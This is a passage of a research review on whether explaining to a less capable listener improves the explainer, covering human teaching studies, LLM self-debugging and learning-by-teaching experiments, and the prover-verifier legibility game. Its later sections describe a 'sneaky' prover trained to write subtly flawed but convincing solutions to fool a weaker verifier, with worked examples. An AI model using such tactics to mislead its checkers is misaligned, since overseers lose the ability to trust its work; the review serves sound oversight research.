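In Rozenblit and Keil's experiments, people rated their own understanding lower after writing explanations that nobody had to respond to, so this effect doesn't require a weaker listener. But a lower rating only means that people have become less confident, and they still have to fill the gap they have found.

### What a live listener adds

Kobayashi (2019), in *Interactivity*, distinguishes explaining to oneself, teaching indirectly through a video or written text, and teaching face to face. The table compares students who expected to teach, and students who expected to teach and then did, with students who studied without expecting to teach. It gives how much more the first two groups learned, in standard deviations.

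| What the students did | Number of comparisons | Average benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Expected to teach indirectly | 18 | 0.27 |
| Expected to teach face to face | 10 | 0.50 |
| Taught indirectly without having expected to | 2 | 0.23 |
| Expected to teach indirectly, then did | 12 | 0.48 |
| Expected to teach face to face, then did | 4 | 0.84 |

The difference between 0.48 and 0.84 is large, but the higher figure comes from only four comparisons. The face-to-face and indirect results also come mostly from different experiments, with different students and materials. Kobayashi knew of only two experiments that compared the two directly. In both, students learned more from teaching face to face than from explaining on video. In one, the researchers also tested students who expected to teach but didn't, and it made no difference which kind of teaching they had expected.

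Studies comparing explaining to another person with explaining to oneself have had mixed results. Coleman, Brown and Rivkin (1997) found that students who explained scientific material to a partner applied it to new problems better than those who explained it to themselves. But in Roscoe and Chi's study with the text about the eye, the self-explainers also outscored students who tutored someone in person, by 1.13 standard deviations. Bargh and Schul (1980) found no difference between students who taught someone and students who thought aloud while working.

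Kobayashi suggests that preparation explains the disagreement. Coleman and colleagues told students in advance that they would be explaining, but students in the other two studies were not told. A listener may help only when the explainer has studied the material with that listener in mind.

One experiment in Kobayashi's review involved four- and five-year-olds who had learned the correct answers to sorting problems. Children who explained the answers to their mothers did better on a new kind of problem than children who explained them to themselves. The mothers presumably knew far more about sorting than the children, so a listener can help without knowing less than the explainer.

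### Questions and feedback

A live listener can ask questions, and Roscoe and Chi argue that a tutee's question can make tutors examine their own understanding and find gaps they would otherwise have missed. In the averaging program, a beginner might ask why the program divides by three when it has dropped one of the scores. The beginner can ask this without knowing the right answer, and the question leads the programmer to the fault.

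Questions can't explain the whole benefit. The partners in Coleman and colleagues' experiment and the mothers in the sorting experiment helped without exchanging questions. In one of the two direct comparisons with video, face-to-face explanation also had an advantage when nobody asked questions.

A listener's mistakes can also help. Kobayashi describes experiments in which some tutors taught a student and then watched the student take a test, while others taught the same student repeatedly. The tutors who watched the test understood the material better afterwards. Seeing where a student goes wrong may show a tutor which part of the explanation was missing or unclear. This can be harder to tell during a lesson, because a student may nod without understanding, and inexperienced tutors may struggle to interpret a student's reactions while explaining.

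Feedback can help even without a conversation. In a study that Lachner and colleagues review, students wrote an explanation of solar cells for an imagined reader. Those who received feedback were better at answering questions that required them to apply the material to new situations, apparently because their explanations were more coherent.

However, a listener who asks explainers how confident they are may help some people and hurt others. Double and Birney report that students who rated their confidence after each visual-pattern problem did better than students who gave no ratings. In a second experiment, with older adults, the ratings helped people who were confident in their reasoning but hurt those who weren't, even after the researchers accounted for how well each person reasoned at the start. The researchers think the ratings drew people's attention to their existing beliefs about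 their ability. A question about a particular step may be safer, because it directs attention to the work.

### Silent and imagined listeners

A rubber duck is more like an imagined listener than a student being tutored. In many experiments, students have taught someone who isn't there, usually on video, with results ranging from clear benefits to none, and a few cases of harm. The closest human equivalent of the duck is a person who listens and says nothing. Lachner and colleagues describe two unpublished experiments on this by Hoogerheide, Renkl and colleagues. Students learned from a worked example how to find faults in electrical circuits. Some then explained it over a webcam to a real person who only listened, some explained it on video to an imagined student, and others studied the example again.

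Explaining to a real listener made students do worse than studying the example again. They scored 0.70 standard deviations lower on new kinds of problem in the first experiment, and 0.60 lower on the whole test in the second. Students who explained to an imagined listener did not differ reliably from either group.

The researchers suspected nerves, because too much arousal (such as a faster heartbeat or sweating) can make it harder to think. In the first experiment, skin measurements showed that students were more aroused with a real listener, but this didn't account for how much they learned. The researchers did not directly measure how aware students were of their listener.

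Adding listeners does not seem to help. In another experiment from the same group, students who made a video for four people did about as well on the test as those who made one for a single person, but used much more mental effort. Jacob and colleagues (2021) had some students type an explanation into a chat window that showed the recipient's profile picture and a question, while others used a plain text editor. The students in the chat addressed their reader more personally but did no better on the test.

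These results seem to conflict with the sorting experiment, in which a quiet listener helped. But the four-year-olds in that experiment had their mothers listening, while the students on the webcam were facing a stranger. The tasks were different too, and teaching has generally helped people less with practical skills such as finding faults in circuits.

An audience may also help by making people willing to work harder. Hoogerheide and colleagues (2019) had primary-school children study a text about photosynthesis over a weekend. Some then made a teaching video, some wrote a summary and others studied the text again. The children who made videos scored 0.71 standard deviations higher than those who studied again, while writing a summary brought no reliable benefit. The video group also enjoyed the task more, which statistically accounted for some of their advantage. The benefit may have come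 from the novelty of making a video, in which case it could fade with repetition.

### Teaching Betty

Betty is a computer character that pupils teach by drawing a diagram of causes and effects. She answers questions by following the links in the diagram, so if a pupil leaves out a link or draws it backwards, Betty gets the answer wrong. Chase, Chin and colleagues (2009) used this program in the study that gave the protégé effect its name.

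The researchers told some pupils that the character was a student they were teaching, and others that it represented the pupils themselves. Pupils who believed they were teaching someone spent more time on learning activities and learned the material more deeply. In both groups, the character had only the information pupils had put into the diagram, so its ability could not explain the difference. The groups differed in whether pupils thought they were responsible for someone else's learning.

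As with self-explanation, some of the gain probably comes from the extra time. For a language model, the closest equivalent to trying harder is writing more.

Lachner and colleagues also warn against equating programs like this with ordinary explanation. Pupils usually complete diagrams or answer set questions, and they often get hints and feedback that someone explaining to a camera does not. These aids could help pupils learn even if they didn't think of the character as a student.

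### Which audiences make people think harder

Psychologists have also studied accountability, the expectation of having to justify one's judgments to someone else. Schooler and colleagues cite an experiment by Tetlock and Kim (1987) in which people made predictions about personality. Those who expected to be publicly accountable for their predictions thought in more complex ways and predicted more accurately.

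Accountability doesn't always have this effect. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the research in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999) and found that the result depends on the audience and on when people learn they will be accountable. When people know what the audience thinks, they tend to move towards its view, because that is the easiest way to give an acceptable answer. When they learn they are accountable only after committing to a decision, they tend to look for arguments for it.

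According to the review, people are most likely to think self-critically when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will be accountable to an audience whose views they don't know. It also helps if the audience is reasonably well informed, has a legitimate reason for asking, and cares more about accuracy and how people reach a judgment than about the particular result.

A programmer who expects to justify a repair to colleagues might therefore test it more carefully, as long as the colleagues haven't already said what they think is wrong. If they ask for a justification after the programmer has announced the repair, the programmer may put more effort into defending it than into checking it. This fits the evidence that people learn more from teaching when they know in advance that they will teach.

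A weaker overseer meets some of these conditions better than others. If the overseer can't solve the problem, the explainer can't conform by copying its answer. But the overseer may also know too little to be a well-informed audience, and an explainer who expects to get away with a weak argument has less reason to look for its flaws.

### Does it matter that the listener knows less?

There are reasons to expect a less knowledgeable listener to help more. Lachner and colleagues cite evidence that people explain more when they write for readers who know less, and the added explanation is the part most likely to help the explainer. Kobayashi also cites evidence that people learn more from explaining when they know something about what the listener knows and understands. For instance, the programmer might spell out which scores the total includes after learning that the listener has never heard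 of averages.

But a weak listener could make explainers put in less effort. In one study of photosynthesis lessons that Lachner and colleagues review, teaching helped secondary-school students who thought they were bad at the subject but not those who thought they were good at it. The researchers suggested that confident students thought they were teaching someone less capable, and that people share less information in that situation. They did not test this explanation, and the students' confidence may have affected their learning in other ways.

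These findings don't isolate the effect of a listener's ability. None of the experiments in Lachner and colleagues' review varies only how much the listener knows. Kobayashi's comparisons vary how much the teacher and student interact, not how much the student knows. In the sorting experiment, the listener knew more than the explainer, and in the experiment with Betty, the listener's knowledge was the same in both groups.

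A direct test would have people prepare the same material for the same silent listener, but tell some of them that the listener is a beginner and others that the listener is an expert. Researchers can run this comparison with language models by changing a few words in the prompt.

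## Does asking a model to explain or teach raise its accuracy without further training?

Language models solve many problems more accurately when they write out the steps before answering, and explaining a draft has helped some models find mistakes in it. There is little evidence that the audience for the explanation matters. The main experiment on teaching raised accuracy by using a weaker model's exam results to choose the best of many finished answers, but it did not improve the teacher's own reasoning.

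### Why the explanation has to come before the answer

A language model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each fragment of text it writes. To answer the Shawna problem with a single number, it must do both multiplications before it writes anything, but if it writes out the steps, it can do them one at a time. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022) compares this to a person working in a notebook instead of holding every step in short-term memory. The paper also found that ChatGPT models fell for trick questions more often when told to give the shortest possible answer without explaining, though they still solved most of them.

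An explanation written after the answer can raise accuracy only if it leads the model to revise that answer. Many newer models write a long chain of thought before they reply, so they may have already settled on an answer even when the reply opens with an explanation. In that case, asking for an explanation can help only if it changes the chain of thought or makes the model check its answer again.

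Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, tested 38 models on 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems, with and without the sentence "Provide a complete explanation." at the end of the prompt. Adding the sentence raised average accuracy from 49.4% to 55.7%.

This probably understates the benefit of explaining, because 58% of the answers contained an explanation even when the prompt didn't ask for one. Asking raised that share to 93%. If the whole improvement came from the extra explanations, each raised the chance of a right answer by about 18 percentage points. But Akimitsu didn't record whether the explanation came first, only whether an answer contained one. The average also mixes models that reason before they reply with models that don't.

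Half of the prompts included an irrelevant passage, which lowered accuracy by about 12 points. Asking models to explain improved their answers but didn't make them better at ignoring the passage. The request raised accuracy by 5.5 points on prompts with the passage and 7.0 points on prompts without it, a difference that could be due to chance. If explaining helped models notice that the passage was irrelevant, the gain should have been larger on the prompts that included it.

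### Explaining to a beginner

Researchers have often asked models to explain things to readers who know less, but have mostly measured what the reader gains. In *Can Language Models Teach Weaker Agents?* (Saha, Hase and Bansal, 2023), smaller models became more accurate when larger models explained problems to them. *TeachBench* (2026) scores a teaching model by how much its student improves, and the best teacher raised the student's accuracy by 7.6 points. *ELI-Why* (2025) examines whether models' answers to "why" questions suit the primary-school, high-school or graduate readers they were written for.

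None of these results shows whether the explainer got more answers right because of who it was writing for, since a model can explain a wrong answer in very simple terms.

To test whether the intended reader affects accuracy, researchers could compare prompts that ask for an explanation for a beginner, for an expert and for no particular reader. They would need the third prompt as a baseline because asking for any explanation seems to raise accuracy, as Akimitsu found.

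### Explaining code to find a mistake

*Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2023) tested a form of rubber-duck debugging on the models of that time. The model writes a program, explains what it does, compares the explanation with the task, and decides whether the program is right. If it decides the program is wrong, it writes another. The prompt includes worked examples of this procedure, but the model gets no feedback on whether its own program is correct.

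In one example, the task is to list the customers who have both "On Road" and "Shipped" as order statuses. The model's first database query looks for customers with either status. Its explanation of the query contains "or" where the question has "both", so the model changes "or" to "and" in the query. The new query returns an empty table because no single order can have two statuses. The third query finds the customers with each status separately and keeps those in both groups.

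The explanation exposed the first mistake by describing the query in the same terms as the question. The second mistake was exposed because the model could see the query's result, which it couldn't get from explaining the query to a rubber duck.

The table gives the percentage of correct programs in two of the tests. In the Python test, the model could not run its programs.

| Task | Model | Before debugging | After the model judged its program | After it explained and judged its program |
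|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database queries | Codex | 81.3 | 81.3 | 84.1 |
| Database queries | GPT-3.5 | 71.1 | 72.2 | 72.2 |
| Database queries | GPT-4 | 73.2 | 73.4 | 73.6 |
| Python programs | Codex | 61.4 | 57.6 | 64.4 |
| Python programs | GPT-3.5 | 67.6 | 68.2 | 68.2 |
| Python programs | GPT-4 | 72.8 | 76.0 | 76.0 |

Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, did worse on the Python programs when it only judged its work and better when it explained its code first. GPT-4 also improved on these programs, but it improved just as much without explaining its code. This doesn't prove that stronger models have less to gain from explaining. Chen and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 followed the worked examples in the prompt less closely than Codex did, and they found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were too confident in their first programs when they couldn't run tests.

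Test results helped GPT-4 translate programs from C++ to Python much more than explanations did. Before debugging, 77.3% of its translations were correct, compared with 78.0% after it explained and judged them. Debugging with test results alone brought accuracy to 88.8%, and adding explanations raised it to 90.4%. Most of the improvement therefore came from correcting errors with the help of an outside check.

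Self-debugging also takes extra computation. For database queries, Codex did about as well by debugging one program as by writing 16 and choosing the most common result. That suggests debugging can use computation efficiently, but Chen and colleagues did not compare the two methods with exactly the same amount of computation.

### Using a student's exam to choose an answer

Ning, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Learn by Teaching for Better Reasoning?*, tested whether a model can benefit from teaching another model. Their first method has four steps for each mathematics problem:

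1. The teacher, GPT-4o, writes 256 solutions.
2. The student, the smaller GPT-4o mini, reads one of these solutions as a worked example. It then sits an exam of three problems that differ from the original only in their numbers, and attempts each problem three times.
3. The share of the student's nine exam answers that are right becomes the solution's score. The student repeats the exam for each of the other solutions.
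4. The researchers add up the scores of all the solutions that reached the same final answer, and choose the answer with the highest total.

The Shawna problem shows how an exam can reveal a bad method. If the exam makes Aliya 4, a student that copies "Shawna is 3² = 9" gets Shawna's age wrong, while one that copies "Shawna is three times as old as Aliya" gets 12.

The scores can also be used to pick the right answer when most solutions are wrong. Suppose six of ten solutions reach the same wrong answer and four reach the right one, so a majority vote would choose the wrong answer. If the student gets two of nine exam answers right after reading each wrong solution and eight of nine after reading each correct one, the right answer wins with a total score of about 3.6, compared with 1.3 for the wrong answer.

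On 181 problems, a single answer from GPT-4o was right 87.84% of the time. Taking a majority vote among 256 answers raised this to 91.71%. Using the student's exam scores to choose the answer instead raised it to 96.69%, or nine more problems than the vote.

The gain came from selecting among GPT-4o's solutions, not from any improvement in GPT-4o itself. The model had written every solution before the student read any of them, and neither its weights nor its prompt changed.

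To mark the exam, the researchers also needed the right answers to three near-copies of every problem. The vote did not use this information, and someone with a new problem is unlikely to have it. When Ning and colleagues instead built exams from the closest problems in an existing collection, the method helped only when those problems closely matched the original.

The exam also took more computation, because the student wrote 2,304 exam answers for each problem. The extra computation doesn't explain the whole gain, since the exam method still reached 94.36% with only 24 solutions per problem, more than the vote among 256 solutions. The known exam answers are therefore probably the more important advantage.

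A weaker student worked no better than an equal one. In a smaller test on 70 problems, GPT-4 reached 72.86% accuracy whether its student was another copy of GPT-4 or the weaker GPT-3.5. With GPT-3.5 as the teacher, accuracy was 58.57% with an equal student and 57.14% with a weaker one, a difference of one problem. The weaker student does cost less to run. On programming problems, students from the teacher's model family were more useful because they followed its examples more closely.

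Ning and colleagues also trained a small model on students' exam scores, which does change the teacher.

### Revising the lesson after students' mistakes

In Ning and colleagues' third method, the teacher, LLaMA3-70B, revised its own prompt and then judged, without its students, whether political statements were false. It started by writing eight example statements with their correct labels, which its students used to classify other statements. The teacher then reviewed the students' mistakes, wrote down how its examples might have misled them, and produced several revised sets. The researchers kept the set that most helped the teacher itself on the training statements, and repeated the process for five rounds.

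After each round, they put the current examples in the teacher's prompt and tested it on separate statements. The table gives the teacher's average F1 score, out of 100, over 14 runs. F1 is high only if a model identifies most of the target statements and wrongly flags few others.

| Students | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of the teacher | 61.1 | 62.0 | 64.5 | 65.4 | 64.0 |
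| The weaker LLaMA3-8B | 62.2 | 66.2 | 65.7 | 64.8 | 65.4 |
| A copy of the teacher and two weaker models | 63.7 | 64.5 | 65.5 | 66.2 | 67.1 |

The teacher improved faster with the weaker student, but by round 4 it was doing slightly better with the equally strong one. It ended up doing best with three students. Ning and colleagues suspect that weaker models make more varied mistakes, which would give the teacher more to learn from. Three students may also help just because they make more mistakes to examine. Comparing these students with three copies of the teacher would show whether it matters that some of them are weaker.

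This is better evidence that the explainer improved than the exam method provides, because the teacher classified new statements without any student present. But the improvement lasts only while the revised examples are in the teacher's prompt. The method also needs correct labels to identify the students' mistakes and to choose among the revised sets.

### Talking to an equal

A conversation might help even if neither model knows more than the other. *Socratic Students* (Ambati, Niu and colleagues, 2025) gave a small model, Qwen-7B, school mathematics problems that it had mostly failed to solve. The student could ask a teacher model questions over five turns, but the teacher was told not to reveal the answer. At each stage, the student made five attempts to give the final answer without showing any working, and succeeded if at least one was right.

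The student's success rate rose from about 10% to 96% when the teacher was about ten times the student's size. The results were nearly the same when the teacher was another copy of Qwen-7B. Ambati and colleagues suggest that reasoning in a conversation works better than reasoning alone.

The comparison doesn't establish this. Before the conversation, the student had to answer without writing any steps, so the conversation was its first chance to reason in writing. A fairer test would let the student reason alone in writing at the same length. The teacher could also have written most of the solution in its replies without stating the final number. And the model that improved was the one asking questions, so it was more like a learner than an explainer.

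On programming problems, a teacher's strength did matter. The two largest teachers raised the student's success rate by 30 and 40 points, but a teacher equal to the student and one twice its size lowered it. Ambati and colleagues think the two smaller teachers could solve the problems but explained them badly, and led the student towards approaches that didn't work.

### Writing notes for a successor

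Explaining something to a person who knows less often means shortening it. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) tested what happens when models repeatedly reduce what they have learned to short notes. The models played 56 small text games whose rules they had to work out. In one condition, a single model played a game eight times and kept its full history. In another, eight copies of the model each played once and left a note of at most 300 characters for the next.

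All six models learned less when they passed on notes than when they kept their full history. GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 4.41 out of 5 in its last four games with its full history and 3.77 with notes. For most of the models, the last copy in a chain of eight did about as well as a single player in its fourth game. The length limit was not the main problem, because the games' designers could state all the rules in 300 characters, and models that received the designers' note almost always did well.

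Most of the loss came from writing each note from the previous one. On the ten games where GPT-6.1 Sol lost most, the average score was 1.65 with ordinary notes. It rose to 3.47 with notes of the same length when the writer could also consult the record of every earlier game. Passing on the complete record instead of a note raised it to 4.29, about the same as a single player with its full history. A rule that takes several games to discover is hard to find if the notes no longer include the details of those games.

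Telling the writer to record its evidence, revise the earlier note, or list what was still uncertain made little difference. These instructions did not make up for information the writer no longer had.

Liu did not test whether writing a note helped the writer, because each copy stopped playing after it wrote one. The reader was also as capable as the writer but knew less about the game. But the results suggest a risk for a model that explains its work to a weaker overseer and then continues from that explanation. If the explanation leaves out details that the model has not yet understood, the model may need to go back to its original work.

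### When writing out the steps makes answers worse

Thinking in words makes people less accurate at some tasks. For instance, they recognise a face less well after describing it, an effect psychologists call verbal overshadowing. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, tested models on six kinds of task that have this effect on people. On three of them, models did worse when they reasoned step by step than when they answered directly.

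In the first, a model sees 15 strings of letters that follow hidden rules and decides whether a new string follows them too. GPT-4o was right 87.5% of the time when it answered directly and 64.4% when it reasoned first. Most other models also did worse when they reasoned first, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not. OpenAI's o1-preview, which always reasons before it replies, scored 57.7% on a smaller set where GPT-4o scored 94.0% by answering directly. Those are different models, so reasoning may not account for the whole difference.

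The second task was to find a photograph of the same person among five similar faces. All six models that Liu and colleagues tested did worse when they reasoned first, and GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 64.0% to 51.2%.

The third was adapted from the experiment by Williams and colleagues in which explaining led people to overlook exceptions. Models learned to sort ten vehicles into two groups. One feature predicted the right group for eight of the ten, but each vehicle also had a unique colour, so a model could instead memorise which group each colour belonged to. After each guess, the model received the right answer, which stayed in its input. GPT-4o needed an average of 2.9 passes through the list to sort every vehicle correctly when it answered directly, and 12.5 when it reasoned first. When it reasoned, it got stuck at about eight out of ten, the score it would get by following the general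 rule and ignoring the exceptions.

On the other three tasks, models mostly did not share people's difficulty. People choose badly when they deliberate over more facts about apartments than they can remember, but models can reread the facts, and most chose better when they reasoned. Reasoning made no reliable difference on a task about tilting glasses of water, where people do better by imagining the movement. In spotting contradictions, reasoning raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 53.2% to 93.9% on one set of statements but lowered Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 73.2% to 68.2%. Liu and colleagues call the effects on these three tasks mixed in the 2025 version of the paper.

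Newer models can still do worse when they reason for longer. *SyntaxBench* (2026) tests simple operations on letters, such as recognising palindromes. Qwen3.6-27B did better in some settings with reasoning mode off, while Gemma4-31B did about equally well either way. *BrainBench* (2026) finds that longer reasoning helps models understand what a speaker means in a social situation, but hurts on some questions about everyday physics, where their first answer was sometimes right. These tasks differ from the earlier ones with hidden rules, faces and vehicles, so it is unclear whether the newest models would still have trouble with those.

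The benefit of reasoning in words also depends on the type of problem and the amount of reasoning. *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) cites research showing that step-by-step reasoning helps mainly with mathematics and other symbolic problems. According to *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, accuracy often rises and then falls as the reasoning gets longer.

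*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) reports a similar pattern on questions about what other people know or believe. Wrong answers were more common when the reasoning was longer. Limiting the length of the reasoning helped, so the tendency to reason for longer on harder questions may not fully explain the pattern. On multiple-choice questions, the models often started from one of the options and looked for reasons to support it. They were harder to mislead when they had to reach their own conclusion before matching it to an option.

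## Does training a model to convince a weaker checker make it a better solver?

A large language model got better at school mathematics after researchers trained it to write solutions that a much smaller model could check. But it improved about twice as much when they rewarded it only for correct answers. Both kinds of training relied on knowing the correct answers, so the weaker checker may not have caused any of the improvement. The checker's clearer effect was to keep the solutions easy for people to judge.

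### Where the game comes from

In a prover-verifier game, the prover is the explainer and the verifier is the weaker overseer. The idea comes from the theory of interactive proofs, which studies how someone with little computing power can safely rely on someone with much more. For example, people who can't solve a sudoku can still check a completed grid by making sure that no row, column or box repeats a number.

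Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, turned this idea into a game between two neural networks. In one task, each image was a ten-by-ten grid of red and blue squares containing a single plus sign, and the verifier had to name the colour of the plus. The verifier could see only part of the image, so it relied on the prover, which saw all of it, to suggest where to look. The researchers rewarded the verifier for naming the right colour, and the prover whenever the verifier answered "blue", even if the plus was red.

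The prover learned to send the position of the plus when it was blue and, when it was red, the position of whatever looked most like a blue plus. The verifier learned to look at that position and reject the false match. The researchers then stopped training the verifier and kept training the prover to fool it, but the prover still failed. They also trained a verifier alongside a prover whose goal was always the right answer. A prover that later tried to mislead this verifier succeeded every time, presumably because the verifier had never needed to check the positions it was sent.

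These results are about the verifier. The experiment couldn't show whether the game makes a prover better at solving problems, because the prover could see the plus from the start. Three years later, Kirchner and colleagues could test this with a prover that had to work out the answers itself.

### What makes a solution checkable

Kirchner and colleagues define checkability by two properties:

- **Completeness:** for every problem, the helpful prover gives a correct solution and the verifier accepts it.
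- **Soundness:** the verifier rejects every incorrect solution that any prover of the same kind could write.

A verifier needs both properties to be useful, because it could accept all the correct solutions just by accepting everything, and it could avoid ever being fooled by rejecting everything. No real model meets either standard perfectly, so the researchers looked for a prover that was usually right and a verifier that was hard to fool.

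This version of completeness requires the prover to be right as well as convincing. In the 2021 game, completeness only required that some prover could convince the verifier whenever the true answer was yes. Kim and Lee criticise the later definition for combining being a good solver with being easy to check, because a model can get some problems wrong and still give checkable proofs for the ones it gets right.

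"Correct" here means only that the final answer matches the known one. The two-line solution to the Shawna problem squares 3 without justification, but it counts as correct because it ends in 45. The training therefore never directly teaches the verifier to reject bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer.

### One round of training

The researchers used school mathematics problems with known answers, including 100,000 that they generated with ChatGPT. They trained the prover on half of the problems and the verifier on the other half. Both models came from the GPT-4 family and had already received a little training on worked mathematics.

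Each round starts by training the verifier on pairs of solutions to the same problem, so that it scores correct solutions higher than incorrect ones. A 1-point gap between two scores means the verifier is 73% confident that the higher-scoring solution is better, and a 3-point gap means it is 95% confident. Half of the solutions are correct. In the first round, all the solutions come from the original prover, and in later rounds some come from the provers of earlier rounds.

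The researchers then train the prover against this verifier. For each problem, they prompt it to play either a helpful or a sneaky role, with equal probability. When it plays the helpful role, they reward solutions that are correct and convincing. When it plays the sneaky role, they tell it to include a subtle flaw that changes the answer, and they reward solutions that are incorrect and convincing.

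Each new verifier trains on the sneaky solutions from earlier rounds, so a trick that worked in one round tends to fail in the next. Early in training, one sneaky solution to a problem about selling lemonade discussed the meaning of the word "lemonade". A later one answered a problem in which two flatmates need to paint 1,150 square feet with paint that covers 400 square feet a gallon. It added up the areas correctly but calculated 1,150 divided by 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875. It therefore had the flatmates buy four gallons instead of three, and the remaining steps followed correctly from that mistake.

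At the start of each round, the researchers reset both models to their original weights and carry over only the verifier's training material. The prover in the last round has therefore had only one round of training, against a verifier trained on more deceptive solutions.

### Scoring three solutions by hand

The main reward formula compares several solutions that the prover has written for the same problem in the same role. It takes the verifier's score for each solution and subtracts the average score of the group. The reward then depends on the result:

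- If the solution scores above average and fits the role, the reward is the number of points above average.
- If it scores above average but doesn't fit the role, the reward is the same number with a minus sign.
- If it scores average or below, the reward is −1, whether or not it fits the role.

A correct solution fits the helpful role, and an incorrect one fits the sneaky role. The table applies the formula to three solutions to the Shawna problem, using invented verifier scores with an average of 0.5.

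| Solution | Answer | Verifier's score | Compared with average | Reward in helpful role | Reward in sneaky role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts from Aliya's age and explains each step | 45 (right) | 2.0 | +1.5 | +1.5 | −1.5 |
| Explains each step but says 5 × 9 = 36 | 36 (wrong) | 1.2 | +0.7 | −0.7 | +0.7 |
| Says only that 3² = 9 and 5 × 9 = 45 | 45 (right) | −1.7 | −2.2 | −1 | −1 |

In the helpful role, the short solution with the right answer gets a lower reward than the clear solution with the wrong one. Because the reward formula puts being convincing ahead of being right, training could make the prover a worse solver if the verifier gives low scores to some good methods.

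Kirchner and colleagues also tried a formula that puts correctness first. In the helpful role, a wrong answer earns a fixed reward of −2, and a right answer earns its score from the verifier. The three solutions would then earn 2.0, −2 and −1.7, so both right answers would beat the wrong one.

But training went worse with this formula. The researchers suspect that the helpful and sneaky solutions quickly took on different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without checking the mathematics. A very small model could distinguish the two roles throughout this training, whereas under the main formula it did little better than guessing in the last round. The researchers say they may not have found the best settings for the correctness-first formula.

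### What the theorem assumes

Kirchner and colleagues also proved a theorem about an idealised version of the game, in which the verifier commits to a strategy first and the other player gives its best reply. Reaching a Stackelberg equilibrium in this game, where neither player could do better by changing strategy, is equivalent to having both completeness and soundness.

Anil and colleagues compared eight versions of the game and showed that the outcome depends on the order in which the players commit to their strategies and see the problem. If the prover commits first, its best strategy is to send uninformative messages, because anything informative would help the verifier recognise false claims. If the verifier sees the problem before it commits, it can settle on the right answer and ignore the prover. If the verifier has to commit to a way of checking before it sees the problem, the prover's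 best reply is to give a real proof whenever there is one.

The theorem makes several assumptions that don't hold in practice:

- The prover can follow any rule that assigns a solution to each problem, and every problem has at least one correct and one incorrect solution.
- Some verifier can score every solution perfectly.
- Any solution that fits the prover's role earns more than any solution that doesn't, and a more convincing solution earns more than a less convincing one that also fits.
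- The players find their best strategies.

The most important assumption here is that the prover can already produce any solution. In the proof, the helpful prover must always be right because, if it got a problem wrong, it would get a higher reward by switching to a correct solution. A real model that can't solve the problem has no correct solution to switch to, so the theorem doesn't show that a model can learn to solve problems by training with a weaker verifier.

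The main reward formula also violates the assumption about rewards, because the short correct solution in the table earned less than the clear incorrect one. The researchers note that training real models may never reach an equilibrium. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) showed that even the similar theorem in the 2021 paper fails if the players can use a wider range of strategies.

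### Solutions that people can judge in 45 seconds

To measure legibility, Kirchner and colleagues gave 75 people up to 45 seconds per solution to decide whether it was correct, and collected almost 16,000 judgments. They included only problems that a model sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong, which excluded about a third of the total.

People judged the original model's solutions reliably. They were slower and less accurate when judging solutions from the model trained only for correctness, especially on the problems that were hardest for that model, where checking matters most.

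The helpful prover's solutions became easier to judge from round to round. By the end, people judged them as accurately as they had judged the original model's, even though the helpful prover solved many more problems. The researchers were surprised that training the prover to write for a small model also helped human readers, because no person had rated solutions for clarity during training.

A smaller pilot study suggested that people found sneaky solutions from later rounds harder to catch. But only ten people took part, with a minute per solution, and they saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or tiredness may have affected the results.

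### A gain and a loss

The helpful prover also became more accurate in later rounds. One possible reason is that a verifier that is harder to fool is a better guide to correctness. Another is that the helpful prover trained for longer in later rounds. The researchers ended a round once the sneaky prover's wrong solutions were as convincing as the helpful prover's right ones, which took more training each time. They saw no important difference in runs of fixed length, so the extra training is probably not the whole explanation.

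According to OpenAI, the game improved accuracy half as much as correctness-only training did. Kim and Lee put the final accuracies at 60% for the game and 80% for correctness-only training. Together, these imply that the original model scored about 40%. The game therefore raised accuracy by about 20 points, and the legibility tax, its shortfall relative to correctness-only training, was also about 20 points.

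Correctness-only training did better without a verifier, so the 20-point gain doesn't show that the verifier helped. If writing for a weaker reader improved the model's reasoning, the benefit was too small to offset the harm from other parts of the game.

The game may have reduced accuracy in several ways. Any additional requirement can rule out solutions that would have earned full marks for correctness alone. The prover also spent half of its training writing wrong answers. The helpful prover's accuracy fell towards the end of each round, and the researchers suspect this happened because it shared its weights with the sneaky one. If so, that drop came from the way they trained the prover, not from the need to write clearly.

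The size of the legibility tax also depends on when correctness-only training stops. A model stopped at 60% accuracy might have written solutions that were easier to follow than those of the model that reached 80%. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that they could have stopped earlier and accepted lower accuracy for more legible solutions, but they knew of no principled way to choose when. Without comparing the two training methods at the same accuracy, we can't tell how much more legible the game makes solutions.

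### How weak should the verifier be?

Kirchner and colleagues repeated the training with verifiers of different sizes, measured by the computing power used to build them.

| Verifier's computing power compared with the prover's | Result |
|---|---|
| 1/10,000 | Unstable training, with weak and poorly legible provers |
| About 1/1,000 to 1/60 | Training worked, with little difference between sizes |
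| Equal | Accurate provers with poor legibility |

With the smallest verifier, the prover repeatedly wrote in one solution to the Shawna problem that it would define "useful concepts". It then wrote that 3 × 5 = 190 and concluded that someone had paid 385 dollars. The researchers suggest that a verifier this weak may be unable to check solutions at all, in which case the prover learns to produce whatever the verifier scores highly.

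The verifier that was the same size as the prover didn't become harder to fool over the rounds. The researchers suspect that a sneaky prover can predict the mistakes of a verifier very similar to itself. The helpful prover still became accurate, which counts against the idea that it improved by explaining things to a weaker reader.

These comparisons may not be fair to every verifier size. The most important setting was how much of the verifier's training data came from each earlier round. The researchers tuned it for a verifier with 1/1,000 of the prover's computing power and used the same value for the other sizes. That may explain the failures at both extremes, though they suspect there are real causes too. The human judgments of solutions written for the equal-sized verifier also come from the flawed pilot study.

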